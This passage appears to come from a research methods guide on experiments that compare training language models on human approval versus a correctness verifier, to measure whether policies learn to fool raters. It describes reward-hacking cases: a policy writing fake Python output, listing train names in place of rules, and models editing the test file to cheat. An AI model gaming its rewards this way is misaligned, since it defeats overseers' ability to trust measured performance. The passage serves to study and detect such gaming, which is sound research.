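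Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the errors are random, meaning that a wrong answer's chance of acceptance doesn't depend on anything else about it. When J is above zero, right answers become more common, though more slowly as J shrinks. When J is zero the policy drifts, and when J is below zero it gets worse. Training a three-billion-parameter model to write Python with deliberately corrupted rewards reproduced the reversal at zero. The type of error also mattered in that experiment. According to Gupta and Joshi, at J = 0.3 the model scored 16.0 when false rejects predominated and 14.6 when false accepts did, compared with 20.8 with a clean verifier.

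Training can work despite a surprising amount of random error in the reward. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on simple Python problems. For each prompt, they reversed the test results for the whole group of answers with a fixed probability. At rates up to 20 per cent, the trained model's average score was within 1 point of the clean run's 89.0, and at 30 per cent it was about 2 points lower, though the margins of error allow for larger losses. Reversing results for individual answers did more harm, and group reversals also did a lot of harm at rates of 40 per cent or more.

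Random errors in the reward therefore tend to leave the correctness arm less accurate after the same amount of training. They do not reward persuasiveness, because a convincing wrong answer is no more likely than a clumsy one to be marked correct.

Real verifiers' errors aren't random, however, and different verifiers tend to make different kinds of error. Rule-based checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, often because the policy wrote them in an unexpected form. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5 per cent were correct. On a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model checking the same problems rejected 16.2 per cent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50.

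Unit tests err mostly by accepting incorrect programs. When researchers gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests, measured success fell by as much as 28.9 per cent. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked a language model for deliberately wrong fixes to real software bugs and found that the existing tests for 14 of 49 tasks accepted at least one. Tests can also reject correct programs. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that for 35 of 122 problems in CodeContests, the tests rejected solutions that the collection lists as correct. Some of the tests accepted only one particular output where the problem allowed several.

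### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built faulty verifiers to see which faults do harm. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, which a computer can mark exactly, so they could track true accuracy alongside the reward. One verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The policy learned to write what looked like Python code, followed by a made-up "output". Gupta and Joshi give its final accuracy as 0.6 per cent, against 85.6 per cent with an accurate verifier. When the verifier instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with that word but still worked through the sums, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 per cent.

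The damage a trigger did depended on how often the starting model already produced it and whether answers containing it tended to be better or worse than average. Training can't reinforce a trigger that the policy never produces, and a rare one that goes with bad answers tends to fade.

J at the start of training predicts little of this. A verifier that accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the right one, on either side, caused a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range by keeping only one side, the verifier began with fewer false accepts, but the policy ended up worse. A verifier that rejected every answer in English started with a false reject rate close to 1, yet training recovered because one of the policies learned to answer in Chinese.

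In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, for example, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave a model some trains, a few of them marked as eastbound, and asked for a rule that explains the marks, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The weak verifier checked only whether the rule gave each train the right label, so a policy could satisfy it by listing the eastbound trains by name. The strict verifier renamed the trains before checking, which breaks a list but leaves a real rule intact. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model that differed only in which verifier supplied the reward. For the copy trained with the weak verifier, the two verifiers' scores separated at about step 250 and were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. The scores stayed together for the copy trained with the strict verifier.

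An experimenter who chose a poor correctness reward would get a control like the copy trained on the weak verifier, which games its reward. Comparing that control with the approval arm could overstate or understate exploitation. Raters would probably notice that a list of trains isn't a rule, so the control's wrong answers would fool them less often than an honest policy's, and the gap between the arms would overstate exploitation. Leaky unit tests would tend to shrink the gap. A wrong program that passes a handful of easy tests is also likely to pass the handful a rater writes, so a control that learned to produce such programs would fool raters more often. If the test suite were as weak as the two-test rule that Wen and colleagues used as their stand-in for human approval, the two arms would have the same reward.

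Gaming can also begin before reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and let them edit the file that tested their solutions. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. When the researchers first fine-tuned the models on examples from a stronger model, about 1.2 per cent of which involved cheating, two Qwen models that had not previously cheated did so in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at their peak. Both arms of an approval study start from the same fine-tuned model, so both would inherit any habit learned at that stage, and whether training strengthened it would depend on the verifier.

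### What ordinary leaky tests do

The verifiers in the last section had large and uniform loopholes. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested whether the ordinary gaps in a widely used test suite do similar harm. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, then trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter coding model in two arms, with the same 250 Python tasks, five random seeds and computing budget. One arm's reward came from the original tests, about three per task, and the other's came from an extended set of about 105 per task.

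The arm with the original tests collected 8.37 points more reward during training. When both arms were scored by the extended tests on tasks neither had trained on, the arm trained with the extended tests was 0.20 points ahead. The 90 per cent interval, from −0.42 to +0.74, was within Zhang's 1.5-point limit for a harmful difference. The leak had inflated the training reward while leaving ability almost unchanged.

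The policy also did not get better at exploiting the leak. The share of rewarded programs that only the original tests accepted stayed around 15 per cent throughout. The untrained model already made the same characteristic errors, and the most persistent group of wrong programs contained no repeated trick. This fits the account of triggers above, since a mistake that slips past the tests for one task does not help on the next. Two other small models gave similar results, and doubling their training did not increase this share. None of the models exceeded about 1.5 billion parameters, so a larger one might still find a trick that works across tasks.

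Zhang also examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original tests and failed the extended ones. Only 47.57 per cent were truly wrong. The others had failed for reasons such as a faulty extended test, an input that the task doesn't allow, or a time limit, so a bigger test suite, though a better verifier, still isn't the ground truth. The first hand audit failed because 8 of 24 verdicts depended on defects in the tests, and its replacement failed as well. Successive versions of the marking rules lowered the share of programs judged truly wrong from 68.84 per cent to the final 47.57 per cent.

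### How wrong labels distort the rater false positive rate

Verifier errors cause another problem when the experimenter uses the same verdicts to decide which answers count as wrong. Right answers mislabelled as wrong will raise the measured rater false positive rate, because raters correctly approve most of them.

Take 100 answers labelled wrong, 10 of which are in fact right. Raters approve 30 per cent of the 90 that are truly wrong, or 27, and 90 per cent of the 10 right ones, or 9. The total is 36, so a true rate of 30 per cent reads as 36. In general,

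measured rate = (1 − e) × true rate + e × approval of the mislabelled answers

where e is the share of "wrong" answers that are right. If e were 38.5 per cent, as in the audit of rejected responses, the same true rate would read as 53 per cent.

An error of this kind would do limited harm if it affected both arms equally. True rates of 30 and 50 per cent would be measured as 36 and 54, so a 20-point gap would shrink to 18. But a fixed false reject rate affects the more accurate arm more. That arm has more right answers to mislabel and fewer wrong ones, so mislabelled answers make up a larger share of those the verifier rejects. Suppose the verifier rejects 10 per cent of right answers and makes no other mistakes, and that raters approve 30 per cent of wrong answers and 90 per cent of right ones in both arms.

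| | Arm with 50 right in 100 | Arm with 80 right in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Truly wrong answers | 50 | 20 |
| Right answers labelled wrong | 5 | 8 |
| Approved, out of those labelled wrong | 19.5 of 55 | 13.2 of 28 |
| Measured rater false positive rate | 35% | 47% |

The raters are equally easy to fool in both columns, but the measured rates differ by 12 points. If the accurate arm is the correctness arm, an experimenter could wrongly conclude that correctness training makes errors more convincing and miss real exploitation in the approval arm.

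False accepts instead lower the measured rate at which raters approve wrong programs. Suppose that raters approve 15 of 50 wrong programs, again a true rate of 30 per cent, but that 5 of the 50 pass the tests and so count as right. If raters approved 4 of those 5, the measured rate is 11 out of 45, or 24 per cent. The miscounted programs are likely to be among the most convincing, because a wrong program that passes the tests will often convince a rater too.

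### Auditing the verifier and the labels

Experimenters can do much of the checking before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. The tasks flagged this way were largely the ones that later rewarded such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing the verifier on varied inputs to find wrong answers it accepts, and Rajan's deliberately wrong fixes serve the same purpose. Where many past submissions exist, the experimenter can directly measure how often the verifier rejects correct programs and accepts incorrect ones, as *CodeContests+* (2025) does with 100 known correct and 100 known incorrect programs for each problem.

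Tests added to close gaps need checking too. Rajan had a language model write such tests, and 65 of the 105 that gave a clear result rejected the correct solution. Another language model had read and approved many of the faulty tests. Running each new test on a known correct solution catches this kind of fault with little effort.

The next step is to audit a sample by hand, drawing from the accepted and rejected answers separately. The auditors should have written rules and no time limit, and they shouldn't know which arm an answer came from. Suppose a verifier accepts 600 answers out of 1,000, and the auditors check 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers. They find 10 wrong answers among the accepted and 5 right ones among the rejected. Scaled to all 1,000 answers, the verifier accepted an estimated 60 wrong answers and 540 right ones, and rejected 380 wrong answers and 20 right ones. The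 false accept rate is 60 out of 440, or 13.6 per cent, and the false reject rate is 20 out of 560, or 3.6 per cent, so J is about 0.83. The 5 per cent of rejected answers that were right is the e in the formula above, and the experimenter can use it to correct the measured rater false positive rate. The correction is rough, because 5 in 100 is compatible with a true share from about 2 to 11 per cent.

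A better solution is to keep two sets of labels, one for training and one for scoring the results. Training needs labels for many thousands of answers, too many for people to check carefully. Raters see a few hundred answers at most, so people can check every one of those. These more careful labels should never feed into the reward. If the same labels serve for both training and scoring, any wrong answer that games the verifier counts as right, and the gaming doesn't appear in the results. Khalifa and colleagues could measure cheating only because they kept the exact arithmetic check out of training.

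Scoring samples from each training stage with the careful labels will also show whether the control has started to game its reward, because its training reward will keep rising after its true accuracy stops improving. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, since a verifier can miss more as the model changes. In a study with two arms, that means four pairs of rates, including the correctness verifier's error rates on the approval arm's answers, which it never rewarded.

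If the control is gaming its verifier, the safest course is to fix the verifier and retrain from the starting model. Egashira and colleagues tried to rescue training by using an accurate verifier on some of the steps. Using it on one step in ten turned a plateau into a delay, and preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Accuracy recovered, but in most cases the policy kept producing the trigger, which only the faulty verifier had rewarded, alongside its correct reasoning.

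## Training two arms that differ only in the reward

Once the verifier is sound, the experimenter can train the two arms. Any gap between them will be attributed to the reward, so every other difference in training is a possible source of error. The experimenter can use most of the same settings in both arms, but a few can't be copied because models learn at different speeds from a learned model's graded scores and a program's yes-or-no verdicts.

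### What to keep the same

| Same in both arms | What a mismatch would do |
|---|---|
| Starting weights, after any fine-tuning | The arms begin with different abilities and habits |
| Training prompts and their order | One arm practises on easier questions |
| Text the policy can see | The arm that sees less has to guess more, and gains more from sounding plausible |
| Limit on answer length | A tight limit pushes one arm towards short, dense answers |
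| Answer format that earns the reward | Raters see a difference in layout that has nothing to do with persuasion |
| Optimiser, learning rate and batch size | One arm learns faster |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting model | One arm can move further |
| Number of steps and rule for choosing a checkpoint | One arm gets more training, or a luckier pick |
| Random seeds | Chance differences look like effects of the reward |

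Both arms should start from the same file of weights, because models with equal accuracy can respond very differently to the same training. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model, on synthetic arithmetic with the same correctness reward. Two checkpoints that both began at 3.5 per cent accuracy reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs. Comparing the arms' outputs before the first update is an easy way to check that they start from the same weights. In Zhang's main experiment on leaky tests, four of the five pairs of runs began with byte-identical outputs, and the fifth pair already differed.

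Answer format can drift during training even when the prompts match. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, trained small models on mathematics with a verifier that looked for an answer in a marked box and otherwise took the last number as the answer. The models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A verifier that credited only boxed answers stopped the drift without lowering accuracy.

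Experimenters need to decide before training how they will choose each arm's checkpoint. If they keep the most accurate one, they may keep a checkpoint from just before the approval arm starts to get worse, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment, and so miss the behaviour under study. Singh and colleagues instead took the first evaluation at or after a fixed budget. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, Verma (2026) describes a comparison of training methods in which one method led on validation accuracy at step 40 and another on the highest training reward over 100 steps. An experimenter who chose the measure after seeing these results could have declared either method the winner.

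### What cannot match exactly

GRPO, the algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt, gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If the policy solves a prompt 5 per cent of the time and the group has eight answers, the chance that all eight are wrong is 0.95⁸, or 66 per cent. The correctness arm therefore learns nothing from that prompt on about two visits out of three.

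A graded reward almost always ranks the eight answers, even when all are wrong. On almost every visit to the hard prompt, the approval arm therefore learns which wrong answer the proxy scores highest. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because it enlarges trivial score differences to the size of important ones. Some of the gap between the arms may therefore come from using a graded reward, whatever that reward measures.

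The experimenter can narrow this mismatch by making the approval reward yes-or-no as well, for instance by giving a reward of 1 for any score above a cut-off. This makes the approval arm less like ordinary RLHF. Wen and colleagues' two-test rule for programming was already yes-or-no, which is another reason to give that comparison more weight than the reading one.

The drift penalty raises a similar problem, because its strength depends on the scale of the reward. In the formula for ideal training, an answer's probability grows by the factor e^(β × reward). A verifier scores right answers exactly 1 point above wrong ones, but a reward model's scale is arbitrary, and two answers might differ by 4 points. With β at 1 in both arms, the better answer gains a factor of 2.7 over the worse one in the correctness arm and 55 in the approval arm. Rescaling the reward model's scores to have the same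 spread as the verifier's on the starting model's answers removes most of this difference. Zhang avoided the problem by using no penalty in either arm.

The same learning rate may also work better for one reward than for the other. Singh and colleagues found that a new way of choosing training prompts improved accuracy, but the standard method came within half a point of the new method when its initial learning rate was doubled. It would be safer to run both arms at two or three learning rates and check whether the gap in approved errors remains.

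### How a learned reward fails as training goes on

Developers usually fit a reward model to answers from the starting model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains that the policy then moves away from those answers, so the reward model has to score text unlike its training data. The reward model's scores keep rising while answer quality stalls or falls. An answer key doesn't depend on which model wrote the answer, although a policy may still find ways to game the program that applies it.

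Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this decline. Human labels would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its score as the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a policy against each proxy. The proxy's score went on rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. Its gain over the starting model fitted the curve

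gain = d × (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL distance, and a and b are constants for a given proxy. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain is back to zero at d = e^(a/b). If the curve holds that far out, a policy loses its whole gain by the time its KL distance is about 7.4 times the distance at the peak.

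The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula to results from these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

A newer result brings in the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that

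gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL distance, M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, σ is the spread of true rewards among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K reaches the logarithm, increasing it further can't raise the ceiling on the gain. For the general reading proxy of Wen and colleagues, which was built from 38,716 preferences, that point is about 11 nats (the unit of KL distance when logarithms are natural) if p is 1, and lower otherwise. Doubling the data raises it by only about 0.7 nats, because it grows with the logarithm of M. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the predicted growth well, but they selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers instead of using reinforcement learning, and they used a large reward model in place of people.

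These curves help an experimenter choose how long to train the approval arm, but they don't show when exploitation begins. In all of them, a model's judgement counts as the truth. When the true reward falls, the policy has found flaws that only the proxy has. Gao and colleagues say that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. Exploiting weaknesses that the proxy shares with the raters would raise both the proxy reward and the true reward, so an approval arm stopped at its peak may already be exploiting raters.

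### Choosing which checkpoints to compare

The two arms change at different speeds, so the result depends on which checkpoint from each arm you compare. In this invented example, both arms start at 50 per cent accuracy and a rater false positive rate (FPR) of 40 per cent.

| Step | Approval arm: KL | Accuracy | FPR | Correctness arm: KL | Accuracy | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 53% | 46% | 0.75 | 55% | 41% |
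| 200 | 12 | 55% | 53% | 3 | 60% | 43% |
| 300 | 27 | 53% | 60% | 6.75 | 65% | 45% |
| 400 | 48 | 50% | 66% | 12 | 70% | 48% |

The gap in false positive rate between the two arms depends on where we compare them. It is 18 points at step 400 and 12 points when both arms have 55 per cent accuracy. At a KL distance of 12 it is only 5 points, because the approval arm reached that distance at step 200.

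Training both arms for the same number of steps gives them the same number of updates and the same prompts. They may still learn at different speeds, so a slow correctness arm may keep a low FPR only because it has hardly changed. The measure of equal training can reverse a comparison. Singh and colleagues tested a reward that scored the intermediate steps of a solution, which required generating a lot of text. It led standard GRPO by 1.5 points after equal updates, but trailed by 7.8 points after equal training time and by 14.3 points after an equal number of generated tokens.

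Comparing the arms at equal KL distance from the starting model holds fixed how far each policy has moved. To measure this distance, the experimenter samples answers from the trained policy, computes the log-probability of each under the trained and the starting model, and averages the difference. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty the distance grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A run then covers the second half of its final distance in the last 29 per cent of its steps, so checkpoints should be saved more often late in the run. With a penalty, the true reward still depended only on the distance the policy had reached, as if training had been stopped early, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings.

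This rule's weakness is that KL distance measures how far a policy has moved from the starting model, but not how its behaviour has changed. Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare optimisation methods, since picking the best of several answers from the starting model improved the reward at a much smaller distance than reinforcement learning did. A policy can also move in ways unrelated to its reward, and a small change in the right place can alter its behaviour a lot. The two arms share an algorithm, which helps, but at the same distance one may have changed the layout of its answers and the other their substance. KL distance also adds up over tokens, so longer answers accumulate more of it.

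The KL distance is still worth recording because it can reveal a run that has gone wrong when simpler measures look normal. When Singh and colleagues gave their step-by-step reward too much weight, accuracy fell from 25 to 12 per cent and the KL distance reached about 30 times that of the lightly weighted runs, but answer length stayed within 1 per cent of the length in those runs.

Matching the arms at equal accuracy can leave the experiment without a control. If the approval arm's accuracy never improves, its match in the correctness arm is a checkpoint that has barely trained. The match may also be ambiguous. In the table, the approval arm has 53 per cent accuracy at both step 100 and step 300, with FPRs of 46 and 60. Policies with the same accuracy can differ greatly in what they can learn, as the two OLMo checkpoints showed.

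The best primary comparison is at equal training steps, because the experimenter sets the number of steps, whereas KL distance and accuracy are results of the reward. Matching the arms on either one removes part of the reward's effect and can introduce new differences. A second analysis should report the gap at several KL distances fixed in advance. If the gap fell from 18 points to 5 at equal KL distance, as in the table, that would suggest that most of it arose because the approval arm had moved further. A gap that persisted at equal distance would be harder to explain that way.

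### When a difference does not measure what its name suggests

Researchers who train on correctness sometimes run a second arm with random rewards and call the difference in accuracy the value of the verifier. Yuze Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* (a different Gao from the one behind the 2022 curves), argues that this difference mixes two things. To separate them, Yuze Gao adds an arm that earns a reward whenever an answer matches the most common answer in its group. This majority reward needs no answer key. The difference then splits exactly:

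true − random = (majority − random) + (true − majority)

The first part is the gain from settling on the answer the model already gives most often, and only the second part requires a verifier.

How the total divides depends on the starting model, so true minus random can overstate or understate the verifier's contribution. In a simulator where the model's most common answer was right 80 per cent of the time, true minus random was 12.2 points, of which only 0.7 needed the verifier. Where that answer was right 20 per cent of the time, the majority reward reinforced mistakes and left the model 7.6 points below the random-reward arm. True minus random was 19.3 points there, but the verifier contributed 26.9.

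There is little evidence from real models. Yuze Gao trained two small models on school mathematics and reports the predicted change of sign: the majority reward raised one model's score by 4 points and lowered the other's by 2. The test had only 50 problems, so these changes amount to two problems and one problem. Random rewards did nothing in the simulator and almost nothing in these runs, but Mao and colleagues found that they sometimes raised accuracy a great deal, so a random arm isn't always a neutral baseline. The split itself holds regardless of these results because it is arithmetic.

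The comparison between approval and correctness can mislead in the same way. Suppose the rater false positive rate is 40 per cent for the starting model, 50 for the approval arm and 30 for the correctness arm. The gap between the arms is 20 points, but training on approval added only 10. The other 10 came from the correctness arm, whose wrong answers became easier to reject, perhaps because its reward did not depend on how well it argued. Calling all 20 points exploitation would double the estimated effect. Reporting each arm's change from the starting model prevents this mistake. A gap measured on one starting model also may not hold for another, since in the simulator the verifier's contribution shrank as the starting model got stronger.

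### Checking that each arm could succeed

A gap between the arms means little if one of them had no chance to learn the task. The basic test is accuracy on unseen questions. On 200 questions with two options each, a policy that guesses will usually score between 43 and 57 per cent, so a correctness arm has to score above that range before it can serve as a control. In Zhang's experiment both arms improved on their starting model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on unseen tasks from the training collection and by 1.6 to 1.7 on another collection. The small difference between them was therefore not due to both arms failing to learn.

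The experimenter should also count the prompts that the software cuts short. Chandna and colleagues did this for the programming task by adding an end marker to every problem description, applying the length limit, and checking whether the marker survived. It is also useful to count the answers cut short, because an unfinished program fails its tests and earns nothing in the correctness arm, while a reward model may still give a good score to a well-written fragment.

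On multiple-choice tasks, splitting accuracy by the correct letter exposes a policy that always gives the same letter. For example, a policy that always answers "A" scores 100 per cent on questions where "A" is correct and 0 on the rest. The experimenter can run this check on the starting model before training.

The remaining check is to train each arm several times with different random seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed varied by roughly twice the error bar that evaluations usually quote. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO over three seeds. On single attempts at competition problems, the new version was 0.1 points behind with one seed, 1.0 ahead with another and 0.5 behind with the third, so a researcher who ran only the second seed would have reported an improvement.

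Some set-ups vary far more between runs. Mao and colleagues trained the same model 16 times on the same stored answers with random rewards. The average gain was 4.5 percentage points, but the best run rose from 13.5 to 80 per cent, so the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Training on a real reward should vary less, since the signal is consistent, but the example shows how unrepresentative a single run can be.

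The number of runs an experimenter needs depends on the size of the gap. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level,

runs per arm ≈ 16 × (standard deviation between runs ÷ gap)²

If the rater false positive rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 10-point gap takes about four runs per arm, a 5-point gap about 16, and a 2-point gap about 100. A modest budget is therefore enough to detect gaps as large as those in the original human study, but not small ones. The formula is rough for very few runs because the standard deviation is then uncertain.

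Using the same seeds in both arms gives matched pairs, which can reduce the number of runs needed. But with five pairs, the exact test that Zhang used cannot give a p-value below 0.031, even if every pair differs in the same direction. More raters can't make up for too few runs, because a thousand verdicts on one pair of policies would measure those two policies precisely but wouldn't show whether another pair would have the same gap.

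## Collecting ratings and calculating the difference

After training both arms and labelling their answers, the experimenter has human raters judge a sample. Their verdicts give a rater false positive rate for each arm, and the difference between the two rates is the main result. That difference also depends on how the experimenter recruits and pays the raters, how they count an "unsure" verdict, and how many wrong answers the raters see.

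### The rating procedure

The raters should be people who did not help supply the approval signal. A proxy built from a few people's verdicts may reflect their personal habits, and a policy trained on it could learn to fool those people specifically. Wen and colleagues based their two-test rule on a pilot with people they call "our subjects", so some of the raters may have been judging programs trained to pass the kind of check they use themselves. New raters from a similar background have the weaknesses common to that group without the original raters' individual ones.

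Before they start, raters need to practice on equal numbers of answers from the starting model and each arm, so that they don't get used to one arm's style. The experimenter should fix the rule for dropping careless raters in advance. Dropping people who approve almost everything lowers the false positive rate for every model, and the result then applies only to raters who would pass the screening.

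Each rater then judges answers from all three models in random order, without knowing which model wrote an answer or what share of the answers are correct. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes similar rules in radiology, where the same doctors often read the same patients' scans under two imaging methods. Radiologists may see a case twice, usually at least a month apart so they forget it. Showing each rater a question only once, as Wen and colleagues did, is simpler.

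To satisfy both rules, the experimenter can divide the raters into three groups and the questions into three sets. The first group judges the starting model's answers to set one, the approval arm's answers to set two and the correctness arm's answers to set three. The second group judges the same models, in the same order, on sets two, three and one, and the third group judges them on sets three, one and two. Every rater then sees an equal mix of models, and together the groups rate all three models' answers to every question.

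When the number of verdicts is fixed, it is better to collect them on new questions than to have several raters judge the same question. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found in simulations that giving each rater a separate set of documents always had more power, meaning a better chance of detecting a real difference. Having raters share a few questions is still useful for measuring how often they agree.

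Raters get the same time limit for every answer, and the result applies to raters working under that limit. A longer limit would probably let raters catch more errors in every arm, but not necessarily the same number in each.

Paying for accuracy gives raters a reason to look for errors, but a careless payment scheme can distort their stated confidence. In Wen and colleagues' programming task, a verdict given with 100 per cent confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if incorrect. A verdict at 75 per cent earned $4 or $2, and "unsure" earned $2. Claiming certainty therefore paid best on average whatever the rater believed. Even a rater who thought a program had an even chance of being right could expect $5 for claiming certainty, compared with $3 for 75 per cent and $2 for "unsure". A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme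 is not one, and say that they wanted to discourage "unsure".

A proper rule could pay

$9 − $8 × (confidence − truth)²

where truth is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The undecided rater now gets $7 for answering "unsure" and an average of $5 for claiming certainty.

Finally, the experimenter should record raters' effort, since raters who tire or lose interest may approve more. Time spent is of little use as a measure when everyone uses the full limit, as Wen and colleagues' readers did. Searches within the passage, test programs and written reasons are more informative, and they also help to detect raters who use a language model. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in their programming interface so that raters couldn't paste the code into ChatGPT. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) warns that even tasks in which participants click an answer for each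 item may not be safe, because apps can now generate the answers automatically. If raters rely on such tools, the false positive rate will partly measure the tools' weaknesses.

### Splitting the approval gain

As before, a model's approval follows from its accuracy and the two rater rates:

approval = accuracy × true positive rate + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

The experimenter can measure accuracy on thousands of questions without raters, and use the raters' time to estimate the two rates. The raters can see equal numbers of right and wrong answers even if the model is right 80 per cent of the time, because the formula adjusts for the actual mix. Here is an invented example with three models.

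| | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Approval arm | 50% | 75% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Correctness arm | 65% | 70% | 42% | 60.2% |

Both arms have gained approval, by 12.5 and 5.2 points. To find out where each gain came from, compare each arm with the starting model:

gain = change in accuracy × (starting true positive rate − starting false positive rate) + new accuracy × change in true positive rate + (1 − new accuracy) × change in false positive rate

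| Points of approval gained from | Approval arm | Correctness arm |
|---|---|---|
| More correct answers | 0 | 4.5 |
| Approving correct answers more often | 2.5 | 0 |
| Approving wrong answers more often | 10 | 0.7 |
| Total | 12.5 | 5.2 |

Four fifths of the approval arm's gain came from wrong answers, while most of the correctness arm's gain came from solving more questions. The split depends slightly on the order of calculation. Using the old accuracy instead of the new one in the last two terms, and the new rates instead of the starting ones in the first, changes the correctness arm's 4.5 and 0.7 to 4.2 and 1.0.

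Comparing the number of approved errors leads to a different conclusion from comparing false positive rates. Out of 100 answers, raters approve 20 wrong ones from the starting model, 30 from the approval arm and about 15 from the correctness arm. A developer choosing which model to release would care about these numbers. But the correctness arm's number is low mainly because it makes fewer mistakes, so comparing the counts would mean mistaking its greater ability for a lack of exploitation.

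### The main estimate

The main estimate is therefore the difference in how often raters approve the two arms' wrong answers:

main estimate = approval arm's false positive rate − correctness arm's false positive rate

In the example, the difference is 60 − 42, or 18 points. Subtracting the starting model's rate from each arm first gives (60 − 40) − (42 − 40), also 18, because the 40s cancel. The starting model's rate is still worth reporting because it shows that the gap doesn't come from a fall in the correctness arm's rate.

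Subtracting each arm's baseline does matter if raters judge the arms on different questions, as they partly did in Wen and colleagues' study. Suppose the correctness arm's questions are harder, and raters approve 48 per cent of the starting model's wrong answers to them and 50 per cent of the correctness arm's. The direct gap between the arms is then only 10 points (60 − 50), but the approval arm is still 20 points above its baseline and the correctness arm 2 points above its own.

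This correction assumes that harder questions raise both models' rates by the same number of points, which may not be true. It also uses four measured rates instead of two, so with equal samples the margin of error is about 40 per cent larger. Using the same questions for every model avoids both problems. However, a more accurate arm leaves fewer wrong answers to compare, and the number shrinks further as the gap in accuracy grows.

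### Why the true positive rate matters too

Raters can approve more wrong answers because they have become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, or because they approve more of everything. *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* makes the same distinction about why people believe false news. Separating these reasons requires ratings of right answers as well as wrong ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a meta-analysis, separates them using people's ratings of both true and false headlines.

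General leniency raises both rates. Worse discrimination raises the false positive rate while the true positive rate stays put or falls, so that the two rates move closer together. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, puts numbers on this. It assumes that each answer gives the rater some amount of evidence of being correct, and that the rater approves when the evidence passes a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which in the terms used here are

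d′ = z(true positive rate) − z(false positive rate)

c = −½ × [z(true positive rate) + z(false positive rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that raters are better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means that they approve more answers of both kinds.

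| | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Approval arm | 0.42 | −0.46 |
| Correctness arm | 0.73 | −0.16 |

Discrimination has fallen by almost half on the approval arm's answers and hardly at all on the correctness arm's. If raters had only become more lenient, a false positive rate of 60 per cent would have come with a true positive rate of about 85 per cent, not the observed 75 per cent. If leniency alone had raised the true positive rate from 70 to 75 per cent, the false positive rate would have risen only to about 46 per cent.

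Both numbers are needed because people who discriminate equally well can behave very differently. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets in which people received advice from an AI system. When the advice contradicted their own judgement, they adopted it 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent if it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43, close to the approval arm's in the example, but a c of about 0.63. These people were no better than the approval arm's raters at separating good advice from bad, and they accepted little of either.

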